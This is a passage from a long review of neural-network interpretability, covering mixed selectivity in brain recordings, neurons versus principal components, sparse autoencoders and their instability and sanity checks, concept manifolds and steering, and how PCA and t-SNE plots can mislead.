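Neuroscientists had already found a possible advantage in cells that respond to combinations. Rigotti and colleagues (2013), whom Vaccari and colleagues credit with the term "mixed selectivity", studied 237 cells in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two of four objects, one after the other. After a delay, they had to either recognize the sequence or pick out the objects in order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

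Many cells responded to combinations of factors. A cell might respond to one particular object only when it came first in the pair, and more strongly in the recognition task. The researchers treated each of the 24 conditions as a point whose coordinates were the firing rates of all the cells, then asked how many dimensions the points occupied.

The XOR example shows how mixed responses can add dimensions. The four combinations of A and B form a square in a plane. A unit that responds to A + B is also mixed, but the points stay in a plane because its response is just the sum of the other two. The unit C moves the corner (1, 1) out of the plane, so the points span three dimensions. There are 16 ways to sort four points into two classes, and a linear readout can produce 14 of them from A and B alone and all 16 when C is added.

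There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to sort 24 conditions into two classes. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these a linear readout could achieve from the cells' activity during the delay. They found that the activity reached the maximum of 24 dimensions, which makes every sorting possible. Simulated cells that each responded to only one aspect of the task occupied fewer than 8 dimensions, which corresponds to fewer than 256 sortings. To reach the maximum, the researchers had to add artificial cells, which they made by swapping the object labels in real recordings, but they checked that this didn't create extra dimensions by itself.

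They also tested directly for information that single cells didn't show. For each cell, they added noise that made its average response the same for both tasks, so by the usual measure no cell was selective for the task. A decoder using the whole population could still identify which task the monkey was doing, and it became more accurate as the monkey had more to remember.

When the monkeys made mistakes in the task where they picked out objects, the number of dimensions fell. The decoder could still identify the two objects just as accurately, so the monkeys' cells still represented what they had seen, but the part of the response that depended on combinations had weakened. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice that had to combine two cues to decide which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, cells carried 86% less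 information about the XOR of the cues when the mice turned the wrong way.

Neither study changed the mixed responses to see whether errors followed, so a lapse of attention could have caused both the errors and the change in the responses. Rigotti and colleagues point out that strongly mixed cells are more sensitive to variation unrelated to the task. A high-dimensional code lets a simple readout separate inputs in more ways, but it may be less reliable.

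### Units against principal components

These examples show what single-unit explanations could miss. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much these explanations miss in AlexNet. Bau and colleagues had found that AlexNet's units match human concepts much better than random directions do. Dey and colleagues compared the units with a stronger alternative, the principal components of each layer's activations.

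Dey and colleagues judged explanations by how completely they describe a layer and by how easily people understand them. One measure of completeness was the share of the variance that a set of directions accounts for. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units, accounting for 80% of the variance took 42 principal components or the 2,782 individual units that varied most.

PCA chooses the directions that account for the most variance, so it was bound to do better in this comparison. Only the size of the gap is informative, and a gap this large means that the units' values are highly correlated. But variance doesn't measure importance to the network. The researchers measured activations before the ReLU, so some of the variance came from differences among negative values, which the ReLU would set to zero.

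Their other measure of completeness is closer to what the network does. They removed components or units one after another, starting with those that varied most, and tracked how quickly AlexNet's accuracy fell. In most layers, it fell faster when they removed components than when they removed units. But each of the top components contains much more of the layer's activity than a unit does, so part of the difference may be due to how much activity they removed.

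To test understanding, the researchers made a row of images for each unit or component, running from low values to high ones. They showed 22 people each row next to a shuffled copy and asked which one changed coherently from left to right. On average, people did better with principal components in every layer. This undermines the idea that researchers must settle for less complete explanations based on units because units are easier to understand. However, someone can see that a row changes smoothly without being able to say what is changing, so the test measures only part of understanding a component.

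Principal components aren't always the right directions for describing a group of units. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built a bank of artificial edge detectors that differed in frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed the angle, while a method that doesn't require perpendicular directions recovered all three.

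### What it takes to recover what units miss

Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. A single direction can represent a concept distributed over many units, like c in the sum A + B. Detecting a conjunction, such as the agreement of two units, requires a nonlinear readout or another unit that responds to the combination. Representing relations between values, such as the order of the days of the week, requires at least a plane. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a similar point with an imaginary network that represents "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. Treating the five as independent directions would omit how they are related.

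Redundancy causes a different sort of loss, because every unit can have a clear meaning, as in the vote on cats. Suppose 100 units each report whether a concept is present, as 0 or 1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to one unit would give the right answer 69% of the time. Averaging all 100 units reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, and the same threshold would then be wrong less than once in a million times. Someone who read an accurate description of just one unit would therefore think the network detects the concept poorly.

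*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) argues that explanations based on single neurons or low-dimensional projections miss activity that spans the whole population. This is a fair warning for the prefrontal recordings, where the activity occupied as many dimensions as the conditions allowed, but it goes too far for the weekday task, where one plane held nearly all the relevant information about the day.

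### Groups of readable units

Units in a group code can still make sense individually. The 2020 paper by Dey and colleagues gives InceptionV1's curve detectors as an example. The angle of a curve explains the activity of the whole group, and a researcher can also describe each unit correctly by naming the angle that activates it most strongly.

Two units together can represent a curve's angle when neither can alone. Suppose, as a simplification, that two curve detectors have the values r cos θ and r sin θ, where r is the curve's contrast and θ is its angle. If the first unit's value is 0.5, the curve could be at that unit's preferred angle with half contrast, or 60 degrees to either side with full contrast. If the second unit's value is also known to be 0.87, the curve must be at 60 degrees with full contrast. The labels "responds most at 0 degrees" and "responds most at 90 degrees" describe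 the two units accurately, but recovering the angle requires both values and a rule for combining them.

The weekday circle could work in the same way if two units lay along its axes. One would respond most on Monday, and the other around Tuesday and Wednesday. Whether real units are this readable depends on how the group's directions line up with the units' axes, and finding a circle doesn't show how they line up.

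Vaccari and colleagues describe an intermediate case in the brain, using recordings from the parietal cortex of a person with tetraplegia who imagined or attempted movements of either hand or either shoulder. Different groups of cells represented the hand and the shoulder, but the cells in each group mixed information about the side of the body and whether the movement was imagined or attempted. A researcher could correctly label those cells by body part, but would need to look at many of them together to work out which movement the person was imagining or attempting.

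## Do learned directions recover what neurons miss?

A classifier trained on labelled examples can find the direction for a concept spread over many units, but only if someone has thought of the concept. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They learn a dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find the circles of days and months.

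### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each entry *i* in the dictionary has a direction vᵢ of length 1, and there are usually several times as many entries as units in the layer. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes one number per entry:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The weights eᵢ define a direction along which the encoder reads x, and cᵢ acts as a threshold. If the reading is too low, the ReLU sets the entry to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the entries that remain active:

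x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Training adjusts the weights, the directions and the constants to make this loss small over many activation vectors, while the network under study stays fixed:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, and λ controls its strength. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used this design in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

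Without the penalty, a dictionary with more entries than units could rebuild the same vector in many ways. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so the values (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same point. The penalty is λ for (1, 0, 0) and 4λ for (2, 1, 1), so training favours the version with one active entry. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a concept is present. If the correct value is 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. Many later SAEs replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest values for each vector.

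An SAE's entries are units in a network, and the ReLU acts on each one separately, so they form a privileged basis as neurons do. A researcher can rank texts by an entry's value, name the entry, and set it to zero to see what changes. An SAE therefore replaces one list of single-number signals with a longer one. This should help when a concept lies along one direction spread over many neurons, but it is less clear that it helps with the days of the week, whose order takes at least two coordinates to show.

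### Entries are easier to read than neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one 4,096-entry dictionary most closely.

One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded to Arabic in the same way. The researchers searched the top 20 examples for every neuron and found only one piece of Arabic text. The entry's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, so someone studying neurons one at a time would almost certainly have missed it. Fixing the entry at a high value made the model more likely to write Arabic script, which is good evidence that the model uses this direction.

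The researchers chose that entry because it was easy to check, so they also rated a wider sample. One of them scored 162 neurons and entries without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of values rather than only the top. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not guess what it responded to. The median entry scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it depends on one rater's judgement of one very small model.

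In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a much larger test with people who had no stake in the result. They recruited 481 participants online and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed the task successfully. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images. Participants had to pick the new image that belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

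| Image classifier | Contrasting images | Correct for neurons | Correct for learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The matched categories made it harder to succeed by noticing, for example, that only the contrasting images showed monkeys. Colin and colleagues think this control only partly worked.

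The researchers learned these directions with non-negative matrix factorization, not an SAE. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images. Like an SAE, this method writes activations as sums of learned directions, but it allows no negative weights. The researchers then tested the direction that was most often the strongest. The experiment therefore supports learned directions in general, as does Dey and colleagues' finding that people understood principal components better than neurons.

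Participants also did fairly well with neurons, which seems to conflict with the language study's median score of 0. This may be partly because Colin and colleagues drew each neuron's examples from the 150 images that activated it most, and even a polysemantic neuron can look consistent across those. The rater in the language study also saw examples that activated the neuron less.

### Errors, splits and random seeds

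An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect. To measure how much the missing part matters, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' values with the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The loss rose 21% as much as it did when they set all the neurons to zero, so they describe the SAE as recovering 79% of the layer's contribution. Their largest dictionary, with 256 entries per neuron, recovered 94.5%. They warn that these percentages may overstate how well the method works, because each further part of the loss probably takes more entries to explain than the last.

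The errors may also be more harmful than their size suggests. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which an SAE's reconstruction errors raised a model's loss several times as much as random changes of the same size.

A larger dictionary can also split a concept into several entries. With 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, they found three. One responded more strongly to letters, one responded more strongly to digits, and one responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384 entries, they found many more base64 entries. Another large dictionary had over a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts.

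Bricken and colleagues see some value in this, since a small dictionary can give a summary and a large one the details. The split between letters and digits also reflected how the model's text is divided into tokens. But the number of concepts found in a layer depends on the size of the dictionary, so it is hard to say how many the layer represents.

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. In dictionaries with about 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

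In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each dictionary entry reappeared in the other runs. They counted a match if another run had an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows the two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most entries reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

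The unstable entries, which almost never reappeared, were active less often than the stable ones, and many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable entries did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

The individual unstable entries differed between runs but tended to lie in the same part of activation space, as one would expect if the runs used different axes for the same plane. However, by one measure, unstable entries spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones, so some of the overlap between runs would occur by chance.

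The archetypal SAE, proposed as a way to make dictionaries more stable, builds its directions from averages of real activations. Its inventors reported much more stable dictionaries, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the runs they compared had started from the same directions. Such runs can end with similar dictionaries even if training does nothing to make them agree.

### High scores from random networks

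The usual way to check thousands of entries is to have a language model describe each one from examples, then test whether the description predicts where the entry is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this test to SAEs trained on language models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). These models had no learned computations for an SAE to find, yet in many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were close to those for trained models.

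A random network can produce entries that are easy to describe because it gives the same word a similar vector each time. An entry can then detect that word, so "responds to the word *file*" is an accurate description. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. Entries from the random networks also responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer, while entries from trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers.

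Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 by shuffling their model's weights. They too found many single-word entries, but could not interpret most of the others. This fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap between trained and random networks was clearer in small models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and made part of the SAE random instead. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, and in a third, they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, they report these scores:

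| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying known concepts from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that good scores can't prove that training found meaningful directions. They leave open whether it did, partly because the limited version could still learn a lot. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target direction perpendicular to that starting point. That is almost 30 times the typical value for random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions.

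Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known, random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, although they reconstructed about 71% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the directions.

The test was hard because, with 20 directions active in 100 dimensions, the others add noise of about 0.45 to each direction's signal of 1. But when every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered 3 out of 3,200. The data contained enough information to recover nearly all the directions, but an SAE could reconstruct much of the data without finding them.

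A correct description of when an entry is active may also fail to explain what the entry does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights to work out which words each entry makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of entries favoured a coherent set of words. That fraction depends heavily on thresholds they chose, each set so that half the entries in one layer pass. Their test of cause and effect provides stronger evidence. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing an entry that passed the thresholds changed the predicted word's score more than removing a comparable entry that failed. Entries that failed may still have other effects, such as influencing which earlier words the model attends to.

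### Capturing a shape or tiling it

All these tests treat an entry as something to judge by itself. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that this is often the mistake. They start from a different model of activations:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

Each m is a point on a manifold, a curved shape that represents one concept. Only a few of the model's many manifolds contribute to any one activation vector. One term might be a position on a circle of weekdays and another a position along a curve of temperatures. If every manifold were a straight ray from the origin, the formula would reduce to the sum of directions that SAEs assume.

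Bhalla and colleagues looked for such shapes by giving Llama-3.1-8B prompts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, an age, a year or the code for a colour. PCA plots of the activations showed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving the activation step by step between points on a shape changed the model's predictions smoothly, for instance from "cold" towards "hot".

The smooth change alone doesn't show that the points in between mean anything, because a network's output changes gradually along almost any short path. Points between temperatures plausibly have meaning, but Gupta and colleagues found little sign that positions between weekdays do.

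An SAE could represent the weekday circle in two ways. One is to use two entries with the values 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, where θ is the day's angle. The added 1 keeps the values from being negative, and the constant b shifts the circle back into place. Both entries are active on every day, and together they give the day's exact position. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, meaning that a small, fixed group of entries spans the whole shape.

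Alternatively, the SAE could use seven entries, one pointing at each day, with only one active at a time. This is called tiling, because each entry covers its own part of the shape. When the parts hardly overlap, as in this example, it is called shattering.

The seven entries would be much easier to label because each has an obvious name, such as "Monday", but the list of names leaves out the order of the days. The two entries that capture the circle preserve that order, though neither makes much sense alone, since 1 + cos θ has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday. Someone who scored the entries one by one would therefore prefer the seven-entry dictionary, even though it hides the circle.

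The sparsity penalty is also lower for tiling. On a circle of radius 1, the two capturing entries add up to 2 on average, while the tiling entry has a value of 1. An SAE with spare entries can therefore halve this part of its penalty by tiling, without losing accuracy.

In a third possibility, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution, many entries cover the shape. Each responds to a broad stretch of it, and several are active at every point. For example, an SAE might use ten entries for the days of the week, with four active on Monday and four on Tuesday, some of them the same. Dilution uses more entries than capture, and its entries are harder to label clearly than those in shattering.

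They also prove that a dictionary can capture a shape under strict conditions. For a shape that lies in *k* dimensions, the dictionary must contain *k* entries that span those dimensions, and the cosine between any two entries must stay below 1/(2*k* − 1). For a circle, *k* is 2 and the limit is one third. Seven entries, one for each day of the week, would exceed that limit because the entries for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62. The proof assumes an ideal search for the right entries, so it doesn't show that a trained encoder would choose them.

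### From artificial shapes to a language model

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 known shapes in a 128-dimensional space: six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They made each artificial activation vector by adding together one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 entries on 2 million of these vectors, varying the number of active entries, *k*, from 3 to 25.

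Their main measure is how well a few entries can rebuild one shape's contribution. For a circle, they pick the two entries that account for most of it, set the others to zero, and compare the result with the true points. A score near 1 means the two entries captured the circle.

The SAE captured the shapes best with around four active entries. With very few, it broke the shapes into pieces and shared entries between unrelated shapes, and with many, it used redundant entries and diluted the shapes. Even the best setting must have been a compromise, because fully spanning four of these shapes at once takes about ten entries on average. The test was also probably less crowded than a language model, since all 48 shapes together need only 126 dimensions.

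The researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, each with 32,768 or 65,536 entries, and analysed those that reconstructed more than 85% of the variance. None captured the shapes compactly. Reconstruction of a shape kept improving as the researchers allowed more entries, well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. They conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute shapes.

Some of the entries for years, for example, responded to the last digit, so they became active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. A researcher could describe many of these entries correctly without noticing that together they trace a single curve.

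Bhalla and colleagues then tried to put the pieces back together without being told which concepts to look for. They recorded only whether each entry was active (s = 1) or not (s = −1), and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry *i* is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct tie between entries *i* and *j* after accounting for the rest. Entries that capture a shape together should have positive ties, because they are active at the same time. Entries that shatter it should have negative ties, because when one is active the others are not. Strong ties of either sign therefore suggest that entries belong to the same shape.

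This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that the researchers had not looked for, which tracked how uncertain a measurement was in scientific text.

Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping entries with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this worked poorly for colours, days and temperature, whereas the Ising ties separated the three clearly. That comparison used only three entries per concept, but the result is to be expected because the two entries that capture a circle can be perpendicular, in which case grouping by similar direction would not put them together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that how much two entries affect each other in a reconstruction depends on how often and how strongly they are active together, as well as on their angle.

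Diluted shapes are the hardest to recover because their entries have both positive and negative ties. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping entries after training a workaround and would prefer a method that looks for shapes from the start.

### Why pushing along one entry can fail

Researchers often test an entry by steering, which means increasing the entry's value and watching the model's output. If the entry covers part of a curved shape, steering can produce an activation the model never normally has.

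Suppose the model represents Monday as the point (1, 0) on the weekday circle and Tuesday as (0.62, 0.78). A researcher who wants to change Monday to Tuesday might add the "Tuesday" direction at strength 1. The result is (1.62, 0.78), which is halfway to Tuesday in angle and 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. At strength 3, the point has moved 39 of the 51 degrees to Tuesday, but it is 3.7 times as far out as a real day. No strength reaches Tuesday, because adding the Tuesday direction doesn't remove the Monday part.

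To move a point along the circle from Monday to Tuesday, the researcher has to lower the "Monday" entry while raising the "Tuesday" entry. Halfway through, the point is still at 90% of the circle's radius. Steering with capturing entries also requires changing more than one entry at once, because raising 1 + cos θ alone pushes Monday off the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering with single entries is often weak or erratic. Steering might still work when a point leaves the shape if the model responds only to the angle, as Mistral largely did when Engels and colleagues moved its activations around the plane of the weekdays.

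### How much larger dictionaries help

If SAEs tile curved shapes, the geometry should also affect how quickly a larger dictionary reduces the error. Suppose *n* entries point at evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and only one can be active at a time. The largest error is sin(π/n), which is 0.38 for 8 entries, 0.20 for 16 and 0.05 for 64, so doubling the number of entries roughly halves the error. Halving the error takes about four times as many entries on a curved surface, and about a thousand times as many on a ten-dimensional curved shape. A flat shape needs no tiling, because a few shared directions can rebuild it exactly.

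Zaher and colleagues looked for this pattern in 844 published SAEs, covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. They described the reconstruction error with a formula from earlier work:

error = A · n^(−α) + B

Here *n* is the number of entries, α controls how quickly the error falls, and B is the error that remains however large the dictionary becomes. An earlier fit to one layer of GPT-4 gave α = 0.181. At that rate, halving the error above B takes about 46 times as many entries.

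In both Gemma models, α tended to be lower in layers where the activations were more curved and had a higher intrinsic dimension. These two measures predicted α in held-out blocks of layers better than depth did. But curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes in which they varied the two independently. Among shapes with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained with the largest dictionary, explaining 51% of the variation compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. The SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly.

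This supports the idea that SAEs struggle with curved shapes in particular. Whether curvature sets a permanent limit is less certain. In the circle example, the error keeps shrinking towards zero as the dictionary grows, and the largest dictionary for the artificial shapes had only 4,096 entries. Most layers of the Gemma models had SAEs of just two sizes in common, too few to estimate B. Zaher and colleagues describe their "wall" as error that falls very slowly over the sizes people can train.

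### Is the dictionary wrong, or only the way people read it?

Bhalla and colleagues think many of the failures come from interpreting dictionary entries one at a time. Two SAEs can cover the same circle with different entries, so dictionaries will differ between runs even if both are accurate. Steering one entry will often move activations off the shape, and a description of one entry will miss what the group represents. On this view, researchers should keep the dictionary but interpret its entries in groups.

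Korznikov and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite the instability, along with poor results on practical tasks and failures to generalize, as evidence that SAEs may not find meaningful features at all. If partly random dictionaries score about as well as trained ones, researchers need evidence beyond these scores to believe that the trained entries correspond to anything in the model.

The strongest evidence for groups concerns instability. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries return to the same region of activation space. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs with quite different entries placed points on a given shape in closely matching positions. However, any two SAEs that reconstruct the same activations well must preserve the same shape, so this match doesn't show that either dictionary divides the shape sensibly.

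In the test on artificial data, three of the four designs missed most of the 3,200 features, even though the activations exactly fit the assumptions behind SAEs. Curved shapes can't explain this failure, because every feature was a single direction. The high scores on random networks seem to result mainly from a problem with the scoring, and grouping doesn't explain them.

A fairly direct test would be to apply the Ising method to Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs. If it found the same groups for temperature and colour, the shapes would be a property of the activations that almost any large dictionary could reveal, and learning the entries would have contributed little. If only the trained SAEs produced those groups, that would be much better evidence that learned directions recover something that neurons and random directions miss.

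## Can a clear picture of activations give the wrong account of a computation?

Much of the evidence for circles and curves in language models comes from two-dimensional plots. Engels and colleagues recognized that weekdays form a circle by looking at principal components, and Bhalla and colleagues found curves for temperatures and years in the same way. A two-dimensional plot can leave out the part of the activations that the network uses, or show a pattern that comes from the plotting method. Even an accurate plot shows only where activations lie, so a researcher can still draw the wrong conclusion about what the network does with them.

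### What PCA keeps and discards

A plot of the first two principal components keeps as much variance as any two-dimensional linear projection can. But PCA uses only the activations, so it doesn't account for what the next layer does with them.

Suppose a layer's activations vary along three perpendicular directions, u, v and w, with variances of 60, 39 and 1. The direction w is a single ReLU unit that outputs 0 or 2 equally often, and the network answers "yes" when it outputs 2. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows only u and v, which hold 99% of the variance. If u and v are unrelated to the answer, the "yes" and "no" points are completely mixed in the plot, and a researcher might conclude that this layer doesn't contain the answer yet. But setting w to zero would make the network answer "no" every time, while removing u and v wouldn't change its answers.

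The variance of w can change without any change in the network's behaviour. If someone multiplies the unit's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the network gives the same answers, but the variance of w rises to 100, about half the new total, and w becomes the first principal component.

Brain recordings have a similar problem. Cells that fire more also tend to vary more, so PCA may mainly describe the most active cells (Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues, 2022, *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*).

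PCA also ignores everything about the data except variances and correlations. Dyer and Kording (2023) illustrate this in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* with three sets of points that have the same principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians and the outline of a dinosaur. The dinosaur is easy to see because the data have only two dimensions, but a researcher studying a layer with thousands of units sees only a projection of the data.

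### How a random walk becomes a smooth curve

Researchers also use PCA to plot the path of a network's weights during training. The first two components often hold most of the variance, as if training followed a simple path. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) calculated the PCA of a random walk, in which every step goes in a new random direction. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the walk doesn't stay close to any plane.

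They proved that the first component nevertheless holds about 61% of the variance of a long walk. To see why, think of the walk's steps as a mixture of waves, where wave *k* completes *k* half-cycles over the whole walk. Random steps contain equal amounts of every wave on average. The walk's position is the running total of its steps, and slow waves contribute more to this total because they go on adding in one direction for longer before they reverse. The size of a wave's contribution is proportional to 1/k, so its variance is proportional to 1/k². Each principal component follows one of these waves, which gives

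share of component k = (1/k²) / (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 6/(π²k²)

The sum in the denominator is π²/6, or about 1.645. The first component therefore accounts for 1/1.645 of the variance, or 61%, and the second accounts for 15%. A plot of these two components would capture 76% of the variance of a walk that took a new direction at every step.

The plot would also look orderly. As θ goes from 0 to 180 degrees, the walk follows cos θ along the first component and ½ cos 2θ along the second. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the points lie on the parabola y = x² − ½. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the predicted curves very closely.

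They then trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and plotted its weights over 1,500 steps from the middle of training. The curves strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance, as it would if the walk also drifted steadily in one direction. The network learned to classify images, so its training wasn't aimless, but a smooth arc that holds most of the variance is poor evidence that the weights followed a simple path.

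Activations can produce the same kind of pattern when the inputs form an ordered series, such as years. Dyer and Kording were commenting on Shinn's finding that PCA tends to produce waves from any data that change smoothly over time or space, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn called these waves "phantom oscillations".

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, checked for phantom oscillations, in which each component has its own frequency and the slower ones hold more variance. The network's representations of proton numbers instead separated even numbers from odd, a rapid alternation that smoothness alone would not produce.

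Parallel analysis, a more common check, would miss the problem. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which compares each component's variance with the variance left after shuffling every coordinate independently. A random walk's large components would easily pass this test, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that produced them. Researchers need to compare their plots with random data that are equally smooth.

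Similarity that varies smoothly between items can also produce a circle, as it did for the months in the small network that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia. The circle is real, but it doesn't show that a network does calendar arithmetic by moving around it.

### What t-SNE does to clusters

Another popular method, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together instead of preserving variance. It first gives each point *i* a set of weights that say how strongly every other point *j* counts as its neighbour:

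p(j | i) ∝ exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points in the original space. The weights for each point add up to 1, and the method sets a separate σᵢ for each point so that all have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user specifies this number, called the perplexity. The method then averages the weights in the two directions for each pair. Next, it places all the points on a page and calculates a second set of weights, proportional to 1/(1 + D²), where D is the distance on the page. It moves the points to make the two sets of weights as similar as it can.

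Clusters that are round and well separated in the original space tend to appear as clusters in a t-SNE plot, and several earlier proofs guarantee this under certain conditions. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that readers cannot tell from the plot how well separated the original clusters were.

Adding the same constant C to every squared distance does not change a t-SNE plot. It multiplies all of a point's weights by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to both squared distances makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76. Points in different clusters are now only 0.4% farther apart than points in the same cluster, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture.

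Bergam and colleagues used this to build an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor's clusters were much less separated, but its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

This property can also help t-SNE reveal weak clusters that noise would otherwise hide, although the plot can't show that they are weak. It helps because independent noise in thousands of coordinates adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance.

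Small changes to the data can also have large effects. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart, changed the distances by about 1%, and got strikingly different plots. In another test, t-SNE correctly showed two clusters drawn from high-dimensional Gaussians, but the clusters disappeared from the plot when the researchers added a single point at the mean of the data. This happens because high-dimensional Gaussian points lie closer to the mean than to one another, so a point at the mean becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. A PCA plot of the same data still showed the two clusters, with the new point between them.

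Bergam and colleagues designed many of these datasets to be misleading, so we can't use their results to estimate how often ordinary t-SNE plots mislead. The results still mean that a researcher who sees clear clusters should measure the distances in the original space.

### Six months after August

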